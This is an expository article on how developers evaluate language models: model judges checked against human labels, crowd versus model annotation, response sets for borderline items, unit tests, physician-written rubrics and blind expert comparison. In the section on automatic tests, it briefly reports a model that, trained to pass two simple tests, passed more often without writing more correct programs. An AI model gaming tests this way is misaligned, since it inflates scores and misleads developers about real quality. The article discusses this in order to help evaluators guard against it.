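Developers first used model judges to compare models. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), they now also use them to provide rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter training data written by other models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rules of thumb, such as asking several times and combining the results. Model judges, like people, can be inconsistent when they rate the same thing twice, a problem that Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured across several tasks in *Rating Roulette*. Repetition helps with this inconsistency, but it doesn't remove a preference that a judge shows every time.

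Developers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with human labels. This is circular if they wanted a judge because those labels were unreliable. Suppose the labels are right 75% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the raters', will agree with the labels on only 70% of items. A second judge that copies the raters' choices 95% of the time, including their mistakes, will be right on about 73% of items. Choosing by agreement would favor the second judge, which makes almost three times as many errors.

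Sometimes a model also writes the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) checks judges of code quality on 54 items. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this "a real weakness", because most of its agreement figures compare one model's output with another's. The judges and the systems they judged all belonged to a single model family, so errors common to that family would be hard to detect.

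To avoid this circularity, a developer needs gold labels made by people under a controlled protocol, or items whose answers are known in some other way. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric Match* that this requires the human labour the judge was supposed to save. They cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist. At that rate, 400 comparisons of five minutes each would cost almost $17,000.

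Their own method is designed to get more from each human label. If the budget allows for 50 labels, the software draws 20 random sets of 50 items. For each set, it calculates how closely the judge agrees with several other models, and this calculation costs little. It then picks the set where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the full dataset, and people label only those items. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7% compared with random selection and cut the number of human labels needed by 32.5%. In a medical example, it saved up to $1,041.67.

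The method works if a set that is typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues tested this assumption on real human labels, and on average it held well enough to help. But unlike a random sample, the method doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be right on average, and it still measures only agreement with the human labels.

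Correcting a judge with a few gold labels also has a limit. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Developers face this limit when they most want help, because a new model may be better than any judge they have.

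### Models and crowd workers on the same texts

Model judges can still be better than the raters they replace. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three authors, who are PhD students in political science or public policy, labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them. Thirteen language models followed the same written instructions.

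The models agreed more with the people in studies where the people agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where the three people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the people's average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas with them between 0.29 and 0.44.

The researchers also paid 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each. For each study, they chose the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. On these texts, the models had an average alpha of 0.329 with the three authors, compared with 0.199 for the crowd workers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.23. The models agreed with the authors more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

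This is good evidence that a recent model can follow written definitions more closely than a typical crowd worker. But the 0.199 is for individual workers. About 11 people worked on each task, and their majority vote would probably have matched the authors better, just as the majority vote matched the expert better in the TikTok study. Nakamura and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to help write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. They reached the same main conclusions, though, when they reran their main analysis on three studies for which the original researchers had written detailed instructions.

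Nakamura and colleagues go further and argue that label quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders. The agreement figures can't establish this, because models that resemble people this closely may also share their mistakes, such as finding fewer errors in confident prose. Most of the tasks also involved identifying what a text was about or how it was phrased, which is quite different from judging which of two medical answers is correct.

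Their explanation for the disagreements is more convincing. The models disagreed most about the texts that also divided the three authors. Five specialists with PhDs, recruited for two of the studies, agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 60% of the time on texts the models disagreed on. Disagreement even among specialists suggests that the texts or the definitions were ambiguous.

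The three authors then rewrote the instructions for one study with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Part of the increase may come from familiarity, since they had already seen the texts and had written the new rules. But agreement with the authors also rose for most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

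Disagreement among models can therefore help a developer find unclear instructions. If several judges split over whether a reply to the nervous speaker is "helpful", someone should read that item and decide what the word should cover. But disagreement never reveals items on which every model makes the same mistake, so people should also check a random sample.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

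A forced choice hides cases in which a rater finds more than one answer acceptable, as in the Malaysian study. This can also distort tests of model judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with response sets, in which a rater marks every option she considers reasonable, even both "toxic" and "not toxic".

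In an invented example, raters judge whether 100 chatbot answers are toxic. Sixty are clear cases. The raters think the other 40 could reasonably go either way, but when forced to pick, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and choose "not toxic". Two model judges label the same answers.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases labelled correctly | 57 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Borderline cases recognised as borderline | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
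| Borderline cases called "not toxic" when forced to choose | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agreement with raters, forced choice | 67% | 90% |
| Agreement with raters, response sets | 97% | 50% |

Judge 1 assesses the answers much as the raters do, but in doubtful cases it chooses the opposite option. Judge 2 makes more mistakes on clear cases and never identifies a case as doubtful, yet it looks far better under forced choice.

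The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests this on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The difference should be small when most items have one clear answer.

Adding a "both are reasonable" option and telling raters when to use it solves much of the problem for yes-or-no questions. The developer must then decide how to treat an answer that many raters consider borderline. A children's education service might block it, while a research tool might allow it. Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a policy decision, which cannot be derived from a measure of rater agreement.

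The problem also affects prediction-powered inference, because that method treats one human rating per audited item as correct. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. If 20% of comparisons have two defensible winners, and chatbot A clearly wins another 45%, A's win rate lies between 45% and 65%. So that people don't have to read every item, they use disagreement among models to estimate which items are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have checked. The range may be too wide to show which chatbot is better, but a single figure would have hidden that uncertainty.

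### What automatic checks miss

For some tasks, a computer can check the result directly. A unit test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A confident explanation of the program doesn't affect the result, and the test takes almost no effort to repeat, so it is usually a better check on correctness than asking someone which program looks right.

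A test checks only the cases that its author thought of. A program can pass every test and still fail on an empty file, expose users' passwords or be impossible for a colleague to maintain. Tests can also reject correct work. For example, a program that correctly lists appointments in date order may fail because the test expects a date format not specified in the instructions. Tests also depend on human judgment, because someone has to decide what to test and what the right output is.

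*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses two error rates to correct the results of model judges, and they apply equally to tests. If p is the share of programs that are correct, then

measured pass rate = p × (share of correct programs that pass) + (1 − p) × (share of incorrect programs that pass)

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. A model that writes correct programs half the time will score 52.5%, which is close to its true rate. One that is right 90% of the time will score 86.5%, and a perfect one will score only 95%. Faulty tests matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the recorded failures. To estimate the two error rates, someone has to read a sample of the programs that passed and a sample of those that failed.

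Training on the tests can change those rates. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, and training hardly made the programs more correct. Suppose training raises the share of incorrect programs that pass from 10% to 40% in the example above. The first model's score will then rise from 52.5% to 67.5%, even though it is still right half the time. A developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and having people read some of the programs that pass.

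### Learning from what communities accept

Another substitute uses neither tests nor labels. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train models on the replies that an online community lets stand. Their software turns each reply into an embedding, finds similar conversations, and scores a new reply by how close it is to replies the community accepted in those conversations. It then uses the scores to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so nobody has to compare answers by hand.

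The judgments come from members who vote and moderators who remove posts. Gerard and Volkova also needed human preferences to show that the method works. They first tested it against votes in five Reddit communities and later had annotators, experts and model judges compare the trained models' replies.

This could be useful for communities that can't afford to collect labels or that distrust outside raters. But as Gerard and Volkova stress, acceptance is not endorsement, and it mostly reflects the people who are able and willing to take part. One of their applications is to support forums for people with eating disorders, where a reply can fit in and still be bad advice. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to check what the model learns.

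### Expert criteria and blind comparison

Medical advice is hard to check with a program. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. If someone describes stroke symptoms, a criterion might award points for telling them to call an ambulance at once. HealthBench uses a language model to check which criteria each answer meets.

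A critic can challenge a particular criterion as wrong or too heavily weighted. But the criteria only cover what the physicians anticipated, so an answer may lose no points for an unusual mistake. Physicians also had to decide how many points each item was worth, which is partly a value judgment. The model that applies the criteria needs checking too. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the grading but doesn't show that patients would do better with a higher-scoring chatbot.

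GDPval, which OpenAI also released in 2025, uses direct comparison. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set its tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. This tests finished work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and lets experts penalise faults that nobody had listed in advance.

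By OpenAI's measure, the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The experts' rate is about the same as the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors, but the tasks and calculations differ, so the comparison doesn't show that contractors judge as well as experts. Hiring experienced people and hiding the source of the work don't guarantee agreement, since two good lawyers may want different things from the same contract.

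Expert comparison is also hard to keep up to date. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of European executives' decision tasks, argues that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work but acknowledges that different evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes increasingly impractical as the organisers lose access to the original experts. A new panel could judge some saved answers, as suggested earlier for Arena's voters, to show how far its standards differ from the original panel's. Written criteria are easier to reuse because a developer can apply them to a new model without bringing the experts back.

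### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends on what the developer wants to know and how often it needs an answer.

| Question | Suitable remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wins overall, when many cheap labels already exist? | Experts relabel a random sample | Several hundred expert judgments for each pair of chatbots |
| Did today's change make the chatbot better or worse? | A model judge tested against gold labels | Little per answer, but a new test whenever the judge or the type of task changes |
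| Is this program or calculation correct? | Automatic tests | Writing the tests and reading samples of passes and failures |
| Does this medical answer include what it should? | Criteria written by experts | Experts' time for each prompt, then little for each new answer |
| Is this report or spreadsheet good professional work? | Blind comparison by experts | Experts' time for every answer, and again for each new model |
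| Is this borderline answer acceptable? | Response sets and a stated threshold | More work for raters and sometimes no clear winner |

A developer with cheap labels can start by having experts relabel 100 random items. If the experts disagree with about ten of the cheap labels, it is worth buying more cheap labels and a modest expert audit. If they disagree with 25 or more, the money is usually better spent on expert judgments or on writing a clearer question.
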